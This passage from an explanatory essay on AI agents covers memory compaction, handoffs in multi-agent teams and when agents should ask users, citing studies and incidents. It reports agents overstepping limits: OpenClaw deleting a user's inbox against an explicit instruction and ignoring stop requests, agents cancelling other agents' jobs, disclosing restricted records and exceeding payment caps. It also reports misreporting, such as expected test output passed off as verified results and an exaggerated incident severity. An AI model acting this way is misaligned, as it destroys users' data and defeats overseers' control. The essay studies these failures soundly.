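| Overwrite the original | Only if the folder keeps earlier versions | Save a copy |
| Email the report | No, though it can send a correction | Leave the email as a draft |

Tool descriptions do not always include this information. Nothing in the name "volumeDelete" or its one argument told the agent whether an undo existed.

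Railway has since changed the API so that deletions made through it now wait 48 hours too. It also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment, and staged changes, which take effect only after someone reviews and deploys them. These controls work even if the model misreads the request. The PocketOS agent's call would have failed if its token had been restricted to staging.

A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. A missing production database is obvious within minutes, but a user may not open an emptied source file for weeks.

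## Memory: keeping the goal and its limits in view

The manager could have guarded against a wrong email by adding "Let me see it before it goes out" to her request. That instruction helps only if it is still in the agent's input when the agent reaches the email step. It would be in an eight-step run, but in a run of several hundred steps, the harness may have replaced the start of the history with a summary that leaves the instruction out.

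### Where an agent keeps information

Agents have four main forms of memory:

| Form of memory | What it holds | When the model reads it | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The request, the instructions and the history in full | At every step | Nothing until the window fills, though models can overlook details in a long input |
| Summary | A model's account of the run so far | At every step, once it has replaced the history | Whatever the model left out |
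| Notes and files | Plans, progress, drafts and code | When the agent opens them or the harness loads them | Anything the agent didn't write down or doesn't look up |
| Store that lasts between sessions | Facts, rules and preferences | When the harness loads it or the agent searches it | The circumstances in which an entry applied |

The context window needs no upkeep until it is nearly full. Most harnesses then shorten the history, a process called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as

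ℓ(H) ≥ αL,

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the most the model can read, and α is a fraction set by the harness. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put α at 0.90 to 0.95 in most harnesses. The harness asks a model to summarise the work, discards the old history and continues from the summary. Harnesses differ in what else they keep, such as the last few turns.

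Some harnesses also clear old tool results, which can help because those results take up space. Salle and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that clearing them improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. In the version they tested themselves, a placeholder replaces the result, but the tool's name and arguments stay in the history.

Files on disk survive compaction, but the agent has to open them unless the harness loads them automatically. Coding projects often keep standing requirements in a file such as AGENTS.md. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) includes tasks that test whether agents treat such documents as part of the specification. If the user gives an instruction only in the chat, compaction can remove it, and there is no file from which the agent can recover it.

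### The OpenClaw inbox incident

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an agent had deleted email from her inbox without waiting for her approval. She had asked the agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw running on her Mac mini, to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts.

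Yue twice told the agent to stop, in different words, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. When it carried on, she ran to the computer and ended the processes by hand. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) says the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that it deleted the entire inbox. These accounts rest on Yue's posts and screenshots. TechCrunch could not independently verify the details, according to AIChief's *Meta AI researchers inbox overrun by rogue agent*.

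The cause of the deletion is not certain. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible because the instruction was part of the chat. However, she also wrote that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and that she might have missed one.

*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. Yue's question had just restated the rule, so the reply does not show that the rule was in the agent's input when it deleted the email.

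### Limits that a summary leaves out

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on this incident. They call an instruction like Yue's a side constraint, meaning that it governs how the agent does a task, still applies in later steps, and can be removed without changing the goal. Its loss is hard to notice because the agent still appears to be doing its job.

The agent ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and had tools to list, read and delete email. A user asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told. The harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, and the agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted email afterwards.

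The constraint survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The researchers reported that the agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the constraint was missing (37%). When they restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries and mailboxes, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is the cleanest comparison because only the restated constraint differed. The results make Yue's explanation more credible but can't confirm it.

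In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into long histories of chat, tool use and research, usually in the first user message. Summaries and other shortened histories kept 17% of the constraints on average. When GPT-5.4-mini summarised histories of 220,000 tokens, it kept between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the conditions.

The chat histories gave the lowest scores, but the researchers had made each one by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so a model could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as no longer applying. The research histories don't have this problem, since each is a single run that follows one user message, but average retention there was still only 5.4% in one comparison. The researchers also examined 126 constraints that people had written in real software issue reports, and no method retained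 more than 28.6% of them.

Users can improve retention a little by marking constraints as important. In the tool-use histories, adding "This is an important constraint:" raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3% for the best open-weight setup. Retention reached about 90% on histories of 10,000 tokens, which suggests that compacting earlier would help. However, a harness that compacts earlier also compacts more often, and each summary may lose something.

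Salle and colleagues measured this accumulation with larger models on ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary starts from the previous one, so a missing rule rarely returns.

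GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. This difference may account for some of the increase over a run if the models that omit more rules also compact more often.

The loss barely showed in benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each performed about as well when the harness compacted the context at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000. An agent can recover much of its progress by rereading its files, but the rules were only in the first message. The study does not show that losing a rule caused violations, because the agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction.

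Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions that real users had given before a compaction in 44 coding sessions from SWE-chat. The next summary retained 81% of them. It omitted 6.2% of feature requirements, 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without knowing which files are off limits.

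The 81% is much higher than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' study, probably because the instructions in SWE-chat concerned the work in progress and the summarising models were different. Even so, compaction can make a complete request underspecified partway through a run, mainly by creating constraint gaps.

One remedy is to keep constraints separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any constraints into a list, which the harness appended to the summary. The lists retained 90.3% to 95.1% of the constraints. Compliance rose from about 54%, which is close to guessing on a test with two possible answers, to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Agents can still break a constraint that is in their input, as the 13 inbox sessions show, and the list can't contain limits the user never stated.

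### Guesses that the agent reads back as facts

If the harness compacted the sales report run, the summary might read only "Q3 report tidied; next, email it to the sales team." It would then contain the agent's guess, "Q3", but not the manager's own words, "last quarter".

Clearing old tool results could do similar damage. The history would still show that the agent had opened "sales_Q3", but not the month columns that pointed to the mistake.

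In one of the inbox sessions, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user prompted the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

Models can also rely too heavily on early guesses even when the full history is still available. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including coding and maths, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then reveals that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before learning about the melting has to abandon that answer, because the correct one is five.

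Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations. When an instruction was split across several messages, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the original instruction all at once. Rewording explains little of the drop, since models that received all the pieces in one message retained 95.1% of their original performance. Reliability changed most. Scores in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models often assumed missing details, answered too early and then relied on those answers.

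A further test, with two of the models, repeated all the pieces in a final message:

| Model | All pieces in one message | One piece per message | One piece per message, then all repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

Repeating the pieces gave the models all the information they needed, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than it did with the same pieces in a fresh conversation. Forgetting therefore can't fully explain the gap. Something already in the conversation, probably the model's own earlier answers, was still lowering its score.

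Newer models still have this problem. When Laban's team repeated the tests on GPT-5 and later models, the average loss was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, although some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests and then starting a new conversation from that summary. The user should check the summary first, because summaries often omit limits. Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), it recovered 75 to 100% of the loss on maths problems.

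Laban and colleagues tested conversations rather than agents doing long tasks. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an agent's working conditions. It converts 75 coding tasks into sessions with a simulated developer, who starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and adds requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start and 26.7% when they arrived during the session. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%.

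The researchers used a model to label the causes of 287 failed runs, allowing several labels per run. Forgotten requirements accounted for about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings or bad assumptions for about 14%. Another 12% were for requirements the simulated developer never mentioned, so the benchmark somewhat overstates the agents' failures. The "forgotten" label doesn't distinguish between requirements that compaction removed and those the agent could still read but overlooked.

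### Preferences from earlier tasks

Memory that lasts between sessions can supply details missing from both the request and the files. Suppose the manager told the agent in August that she counts quarters from July, and the agent saved this. In October, it could open the right report without asking her.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) tests a mediator, a separate model that uses patterns from past interactions to turn a user's vague messages into explicit instructions for the main model. Wizwand's benchmark page *Multi-turn conversation performance on Average* lists scores for a mediator of this kind. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the average score was 94.7 for complete instructions, 60.8 when the information arrived in pieces, and 81.9 when the mediator rewrote those pieces, so the mediator recovered about three-fifths of the loss.

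The past interactions may not account for all of the mediator's gain. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that retrieve documents and found that merging the user's messages into one request fully closed the gap for some types of retrieval. The mediator's scores measure performance, so they don't show how many questions a stored preference saves the user.

A stored preference can also be out of date or belong to a different kind of task. If an agent would guess correctly 60% of the time without a saved answer, using one helps only if it is more than 60% likely to still apply. The company's financial year would probably stay above that threshold for years. A list of team members might fall below it after a reorganisation, and permission to overwrite one draft does not extend to the next report. An agent with a wrong entry may also fail to ask a useful question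 because it already has an answer.

The inbox incident may include an example of this. According to AIChief, Yue thought the agent might have reverted to its instructions from the test inbox. SmarterArticles describes a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within their authority. The benchmark lists fourteen triggers for exceeding it, including information accumulated across sessions.

After the deletion, OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved a permanent rule to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." Tom's Hardware notes that the file it used, MEMORY.md, survives compaction. The rule suits bulk deletion, but if the agent applied it to every task, Yue would have to approve harmless steps such as saving a draft. Stating the scope in the entry, as in "ask before deleting or archiving email", would help the agent tell when the rule applies.

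## Orchestration: passing a goal between agents

After compaction, an agent works from a summary of what it once read. An agent in a team may never have read the user's request, because it works from a message that another model wrote.

### Three ways to divide the work

Most teams of agents use one of three arrangements or a mixture of them:

| Arrangement | How the goal travels | In the sales-report request |
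|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with sub-agents | The coordinator reads the request, splits it up and writes an instruction for each sub-agent | One agent reads the manager's message, then gives the editing to a second agent and the email to a third |
| Fixed pipeline | Each specialist passes its output to the next | A finder, an editor and a sender work in turn |
| Shared conversation | All the agents read and post in one channel | Three agents discuss which file she means before one of them acts |

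One example is the harness that Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built for their experiments in *Aligning AI Teams*. Each agent has its own context window and a queue of incoming tasks and messages. When something arrives, the agent runs the usual loop of model and tool calls, then waits again. It learns what the others have done only from their messages or from files in a shared folder. The run normally ends when every queue is empty.

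### What a handoff leaves out

Suppose a coordinator receives the manager's request, lists the folder, assumes calendar quarters and sends an editing agent this instruction: "Clean up the formatting of sales_Q3. Save the result as sales_Q3_tidy and leave the original unchanged."

This request is better than the manager's in most respects. It names the file, describes the edits and protects the original. But it omits her words "last quarter" and doesn't indicate that "Q3" was a guess. If she had asked to see the report before it went out, the coordinator might have omitted that instruction too, since it has nothing to do with formatting.

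The editing agent then opens the file and finds columns for January to March. A single agent could have recognised the mistake here, because it would have had both the columns and the request in its context. But the editor hasn't seen the request, and if it reports only "done, 14 changes made", the coordinator won't find out which months the file covers.

The editor has no reason to ask anything, because its instruction specifies everything it has to do. A handoff can also leave out information the next agent needs. If the coordinator had written only "tidy the report", the editor would have had to guess a filename the coordinator already knew.

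*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in more than 2,500 runs. The agents had separate files and credentials and acted for different people or organisations. When they delegated subtasks, they often dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements. Some agents asked a peer to analyse documents that only the sender had. Some peers pointed this out, but others answered from assumptions without mentioning that the documents were missing. The researchers found no case in which an agent checked a peer's factual claim against a source. They give few rates, and because they relied partly on automated tagging, they may have missed some checks.

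Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, followed one piece of information through a chain of handoffs. In a simulated sales team, a finance manager says they personally lean towards an 18% discount, which only a pricing committee can approve. One agent reads the meeting transcript and summarises it for the other agents, which update the customer database, prepare a forecast and draft an email to the customer.

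The first summary left out the manager's hedge in 137 of 146 cases. The agent updating the database then had to pick one of four status values, none of which meant that one manager liked the idea but nobody had decided. When the database and a summary conflicted, the agent combining them chose the more definite version in 41 of 50 cases. In 38 of 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the discount was approved or still awaiting approval. Adding fields to the database did not help (12 wrong emails in 30 runs, compared with 9 in 30 with the original form).

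Limits can also get lost when an agent reports back to the coordinator. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which a coordinator asked a web-browsing agent to count edits made up to June 2023. The browsing agent returned a total that included edits from as late as 2025, and the coordinator gave it as the final answer. In another run, an agent reported that it could not yet run a test and included the output it expected. The planning agent mistook the expected output for a real result and declared the code verified.

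Both runs come from the collection behind the best-known study of such failures, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They examined 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, known as MAST, in three categories:

- *system design*, such as agents that repeat steps or depart from their instructions;
- *misalignment between agents*, such as ignoring another agent's input;
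- *task verification*, such as stopping early or checking the result badly.

Acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking accounted for 6.8% of the failures. This count would probably not include the editor's failure in the sales example, because the editor's instruction gave it nothing to ask about. The models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Redesigned workflows raised success by 9.4% in one test and 15.6% in another, which suggests that the models' abilities were only part of the problem.

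### Authority that stays behind

A handoff may also leave out who made the request. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, an employee asks an assistant a legitimate planning question. The assistant cannot open the relevant personnel, finance or security record, so it delegates the question to a specialist agent that can. The employee is allowed to see only the public fields of that record, but the handoff does not include the employee's identity or permissions.

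Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs, and all ten models tested disclosed it at least once. The specialist could use a tool to question the agent that had delegated the task, and the reply would have included the employee's identity and permissions. Specialists used the tool in only 6 of the 90 runs. They asked about business details, such as which fiscal year applied, and only after they had opened the record. None asked who the requester was or what that person was allowed to see.

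The researchers chose conditions that made disclosure likely. The specialist's instructions encouraged it to trust the assistant and answer fully, and the description of the question tool did not mention permissions. The rate of 70 in 90 is therefore not an estimate of how often disclosure would happen in ordinary offices. In the 30 personnel runs, the specialists never disclosed pay, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21. They seem to have judged how sensitive each field looked in general, without finding out what this employee was allowed to see.

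Ma and colleagues then changed the harness so that every handoff carried the employee's verified permissions. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information reached the employee, and every run still produced an answer on the topic.

Even an agent that knows its assignment can go beyond it. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, distinguishes the actions a platform permits, *P*, from the actions someone has assigned to the agent, *D*, which form a subset of *P*. A violation is an action in *P* but outside *D* that changes something. The agent that emails the sales report, for example, may have permission to edit every file in the folder, although its assignment covers one email. (A single agent can exceed its user's authority in the same way.)

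In Kanchi's main experiment, two agents running the same model each had to finish a software release on a shared system. Each had a written list of its responsibilities, but the system let it cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi varied whether an agent's reward depended on beating the other, whether the prompt listed actions against the other's release as options, and whether the prompt stated what those actions would achieve.

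When the prompt did not list these actions, no agent took them, although the tool was always available. When it did list them, the number of runs with a violation, out of 52, was as follows:

| Model | Own result rewarded, effect unstated | Own result rewarded, effect stated | Beating the other rewarded, effect unstated | Beating the other rewarded, effect stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
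| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 48 |

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, committed no violations in 100 runs. Most of their objections were about harm to the other agent, and fewer were about the action being outside their assignment. Models that object mainly to harm might still take an unassigned action that looks harmless.

The experiment put one agent behind and let it gain by interfering, conditions that are rare in cooperative teams. Its list of options is more widely relevant, because a coordinator that gives a sub-agent a long list of possible actions may encourage it to take ones that nobody assigned.

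In a second setting, a queue of security incidents, Kanchi added a check that blocked actions outside an agent's assignment. The check stopped every violation and nearly eliminated the avoidable missed deadlines. However, an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident and so delay the other agent's. The check allowed this because it was within the agent's assignment.

### Work that belongs to no agent

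When a coordinator divides a task among agents, there may be no agent responsible for the whole result. Srinivasan and colleagues studied this with tasks whose goals conflicted. In one, agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The request did not state which target took priority, so it contained a goal gap.

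The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. They used five Claude models and typically ran each combination of model and setup about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for the other two models.

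In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A stronger model therefore does not reliably make a team safer, and a small gap on one task does not predict a small gap on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. The next table shows how much each change to the basic team raised the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points. The last column shows how much of that gain remained after adjusting statistically for testing, discovery and attempted repair.

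| Change from the basic team | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The project manager made one programmer the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which fits the explanation that the lead helped because someone was now testing and fixing the program. The safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing the work, hardly affected testing but seems to have made each programmer more cautious.

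Combining lead and document worked most reliably across models and tasks, although it left an 8-point gap on news recommendations with Opus 4.6. Group chat helped only some models. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system.

The evidence is weaker for the explanation than for the remedy. A language model labelled the agents' behaviour, and its input included each program's performance, which may have influenced the labels. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

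Agents may exceed a shared limit even when all of them have been told about it. In a customer-service simulation by Ma and colleagues, each agent could pay a customer up to $20, but the company's total limit was $40 per quarter. The agents together exceeded the total limit in 47 of 60 runs. In one run, the customer had already received $40 when two more agents looked up the running total and paid another $10 and $15.

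For the sales report, the equivalent of a safety lead would be an agent that has the manager's exact words, opens the finished attachment and can stop the email. That agent would see both "last quarter" and the January column. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test misread requests, so I am only guessing that their remedy applies here.

### When several agents do better than one

Despite these problems, a team has three possible advantages. Each agent can keep its context free of irrelevant material, several can work at once, and a second agent may catch what the first misread.

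The first two help most when a task splits into parts that don't depend on each other. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving both the same tools and a similar computing budget. The table shows how the average score of each team differed from that of a single agent, from the worst kind of team to the best:

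| Task | Relative change in score |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Work in a computer terminal | −19% to +2% |
| Code repair | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could research different questions at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, and used much of its budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent that could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold comes from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may have changed.

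Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. These figures are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The failure rate itself was about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that automatically design teams of agents. A majority vote among five answers from a single model usually gave better results than these teams, sometimes at a tenth of the cost. The main exception was very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

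The researchers also designed a team by hand for a set of financial puzzles, each with a long table of share prices. One agent extracted the relevant prices, another calculated with them, and ordinary code passed the data between them. This team beat the automatic ones, and for most models it offered a better balance of accuracy and cost than the majority vote. Because code controlled the handoffs, the agents had little opportunity to reword the goal.

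All these tasks had clear goals, so the scores do not show whether a team is better at catching a misread request. The discount simulation offers some evidence that it can be. False or distorted information appeared in 96 of the 150 runs, and later agents stopped it from reaching the customer in 60 of them. The sales representative agent, which could hold back the email, stopped it in 35 of those 60. Some designs use a second agent specifically to detect missing information.

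A second agent needs the right information to be useful. In a contract-review simulation by Ma and colleagues, only the legal agent could read the company's policies. It caught the decisive flaw in 84.1% of its reviews, compared with 35.4% for a generalist, but the coordinator sent it only 37.9% of the contracts. Criticism from other agents can also suppress a correct minority view, as happened in a forecasting case described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In another of the paper's forecasting cases, a pipeline turned thin evidence into a confident estimate.

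A single agent is probably the better choice for the manager's request, because it has only eight steps and most depend on the one before. If she wanted reports from forty branches tidied, sub-agents could work on them in parallel. Each sub-agent should receive her original message along with its own instruction, and one agent should compare the finished reports with that message before anything is sent.

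## Deciding whether to ask the user

An agent with the manager's full message still doesn't know which quarter she means. It can look for the answer, ask her, act on an assumption, or stop.

| Option | When it fits | In the sales-report request | The drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look it up | The environment probably contains the answer | Open the company's finance page | It takes time, and the page may not settle the question |
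| Ask | Only the user knows, and a mistake would be costly | "Should the new regional staff get this too?" | It interrupts her, and the work may have to wait |
| Assume | One reading is likely, or a mistake is easy to fix | Keep the report in its current file format | The guess may be wrong, and nobody may notice |
| Stop | No answer is available, and acting could do more harm than good | Leave the email as a draft | The task stays unfinished |

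An agent can also combine these options, for example by assuming calendar quarters while it edits a copy and asking before it emails anything.

### The value of an answer

Decision theory offers a rule for when to ask. Let θ be what the user means, *a* an action, and U(a, θ) the value of that action to the user if she means θ. E is the average over the possible meanings, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each.

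Without an answer, the agent can do no better than choose the action with the highest average value, max_a E[U(a, θ)]. If it knew θ, it could choose the best action for each meaning, and its average result would be E[max_a U(a, θ)]. The difference is the value of the information, and the agent should ask if this exceeds *c*, the cost of the question:

E[max_a U(a, θ)] − max_a E[U(a, θ)] > c.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the manager means the calendar quarter and a 30% chance that she means the fiscal one. The right report is worth 10, and a question costs 2. With an answer, the agent always delivers the right report and gets 10. Its result without one depends on how much harm the wrong report does:

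| If the report is wrong | Average value of acting on the likelier reading | Value of the answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole team receives it (−20) | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Ask |
| It is a draft she can partly reuse (+5) | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 | 10 − 8.5 = 1.5 | Act |

The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so its confidence alone can't determine whether it should ask. When a request has two possible readings, the value of the user's answer is (1 − p)(R − W), where *p* is the probability of the likelier reading and *R* and *W* are the values of a right and a wrong result. The agent should ask before sending the email unless it is more than 93% sure of the likelier reading, but it should ask about the draft only if it is less than 60% sure.

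This shortcut assumes that acting is better than doing nothing. If sending the wrong report were worth −30, acting on the more likely reading would be worth 7 − 9 = −2 on average, so an agent that couldn't reach the manager should leave the email unsent.

The same reasoning applies to looking things up. Say that opening the finance page carries a penalty of 0.5, compared with 2 for asking, and settles the question 80% of the time. Looking first, and asking only if that fails, has an average penalty of 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. Looking first is better than asking straight away whenever the page has more than a 25% chance of settling the question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) relates this choice to the economics of search. In its model, a failed search never raises the chance that the next one will succeed and may lower it, so an agent that keeps finding nothing may have a growing reason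 to ask.

The rule also assumes that the user's answer is correct and complete. If the manager's reply settles the question only half the time and is otherwise uninformative, it is worth 4.5 instead of 9. A wrong reply could do more harm than no reply, because the agent would act on it with confidence.

The principle, which Pu and colleagues state in words, is that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information outweighs the interruption, the delay and the loss of the user's trust. They measured the value and these drawbacks separately, however, and left combining them to later work. An agent applying the rule would also have to estimate the probabilities itself. If it is certain of one reading of the goal, the rule assigns no value to the user's answer, even if that reading is wrong, so the rule can help only after the agent notices that the goal is underspecified.

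### Noticing gaps during the work

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice gaps in a task and ask about them. They started with 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that top models could usually solve. Trained annotators then put three to five gaps into each task, for a total of 1,131. Of these gaps, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguities and 22% were contradictions. One database question, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing, so the right response to every remaining gap was to ask.

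Most of these gaps become visible only once the agent starts working, so an agent that asked all its questions at the start would miss most of them. In one check on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could read only the task description.

Agents asked questions through a tool called "ask_human". A language model compared each question with the list of gaps and returned the stored answer if the question targeted one of them. Otherwise, the agent received "irrelevant question". Each question could resolve at most one gap, so an agent could not clear up a whole task with a general request for more details.

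The benchmark scores the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = questions that target a gap / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that resolves one gap in the same task with a single question scores 33%, although it leaves the other four open.

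The table gives pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs, along with recall, precision and the number of questions:

| Tasks and model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, agent decides what to ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Database, GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 1.7 |
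| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 6.6 |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 1.5 |
| Software, GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 1.8 |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 2.7 |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 4.7 |

The fall in pass@3 exaggerates how badly the agents judged when to ask, because an agent must resolve every gap in a task to pass. If an agent has a 62% chance of resolving each gap, independently of the others, it will resolve all four gaps in a typical database task in 15% of runs. Its chance of doing so at least once in three runs is 38%, which matches Claude's actual score. The same calculation matches Gemini's score of 34%, but it gives less than 1% for both GPT models, which scored 5% and 17%, so the exact matches are partly luck. Still, an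 agent that misses about four gaps in ten will fail most tasks.

GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task and left 85% of the gaps unresolved. Gemini asked far more, but fewer than half of its database questions targeted a gap. Claude had the best balance on database tasks and the lowest precision on software tasks. No model resolved more than half of the gaps in the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common engineering practice that they fill gaps in software tasks with plausible defaults without detecting them.

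Agents did not always ask the user when they noticed a problem. A language model sorted the failed runs by cause and attributed 20 of Claude's database failures to pursuing the wrong goal or making up information. In 8 of those, Claude could have asked the user but submitted its result despite explicit evidence that the result was wrong.

Newer models do better. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark lists scores of 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra, both higher than any of the four earlier models reached on pass@3 or Ask-F1. Software tasks are still harder than database tasks for every model listed.

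### How much success the answers restore

Elfeki and colleagues kept only gaps in requests that agents had to ask about. Pu and colleagues also included gaps that agents could fill themselves, which makes needless questions easier to detect. Pu and colleagues gave five models 285 shortened requests, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user knew the missing details and answered only questions about them.

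The effect varied by type of work. On MCP-Atlas, the set of tool-use tasks, average pass@3 rose from 44% to 73% when agents could ask, compared with 96% with full information. It rose only from 30% to 37% on office tasks and from 73% to 79% on code repair. These are the MCP-Atlas results by model:

| Model | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, unable to ask | Pass@3, able to ask | Runs with a question | Questions in those runs |
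|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 1.10 |
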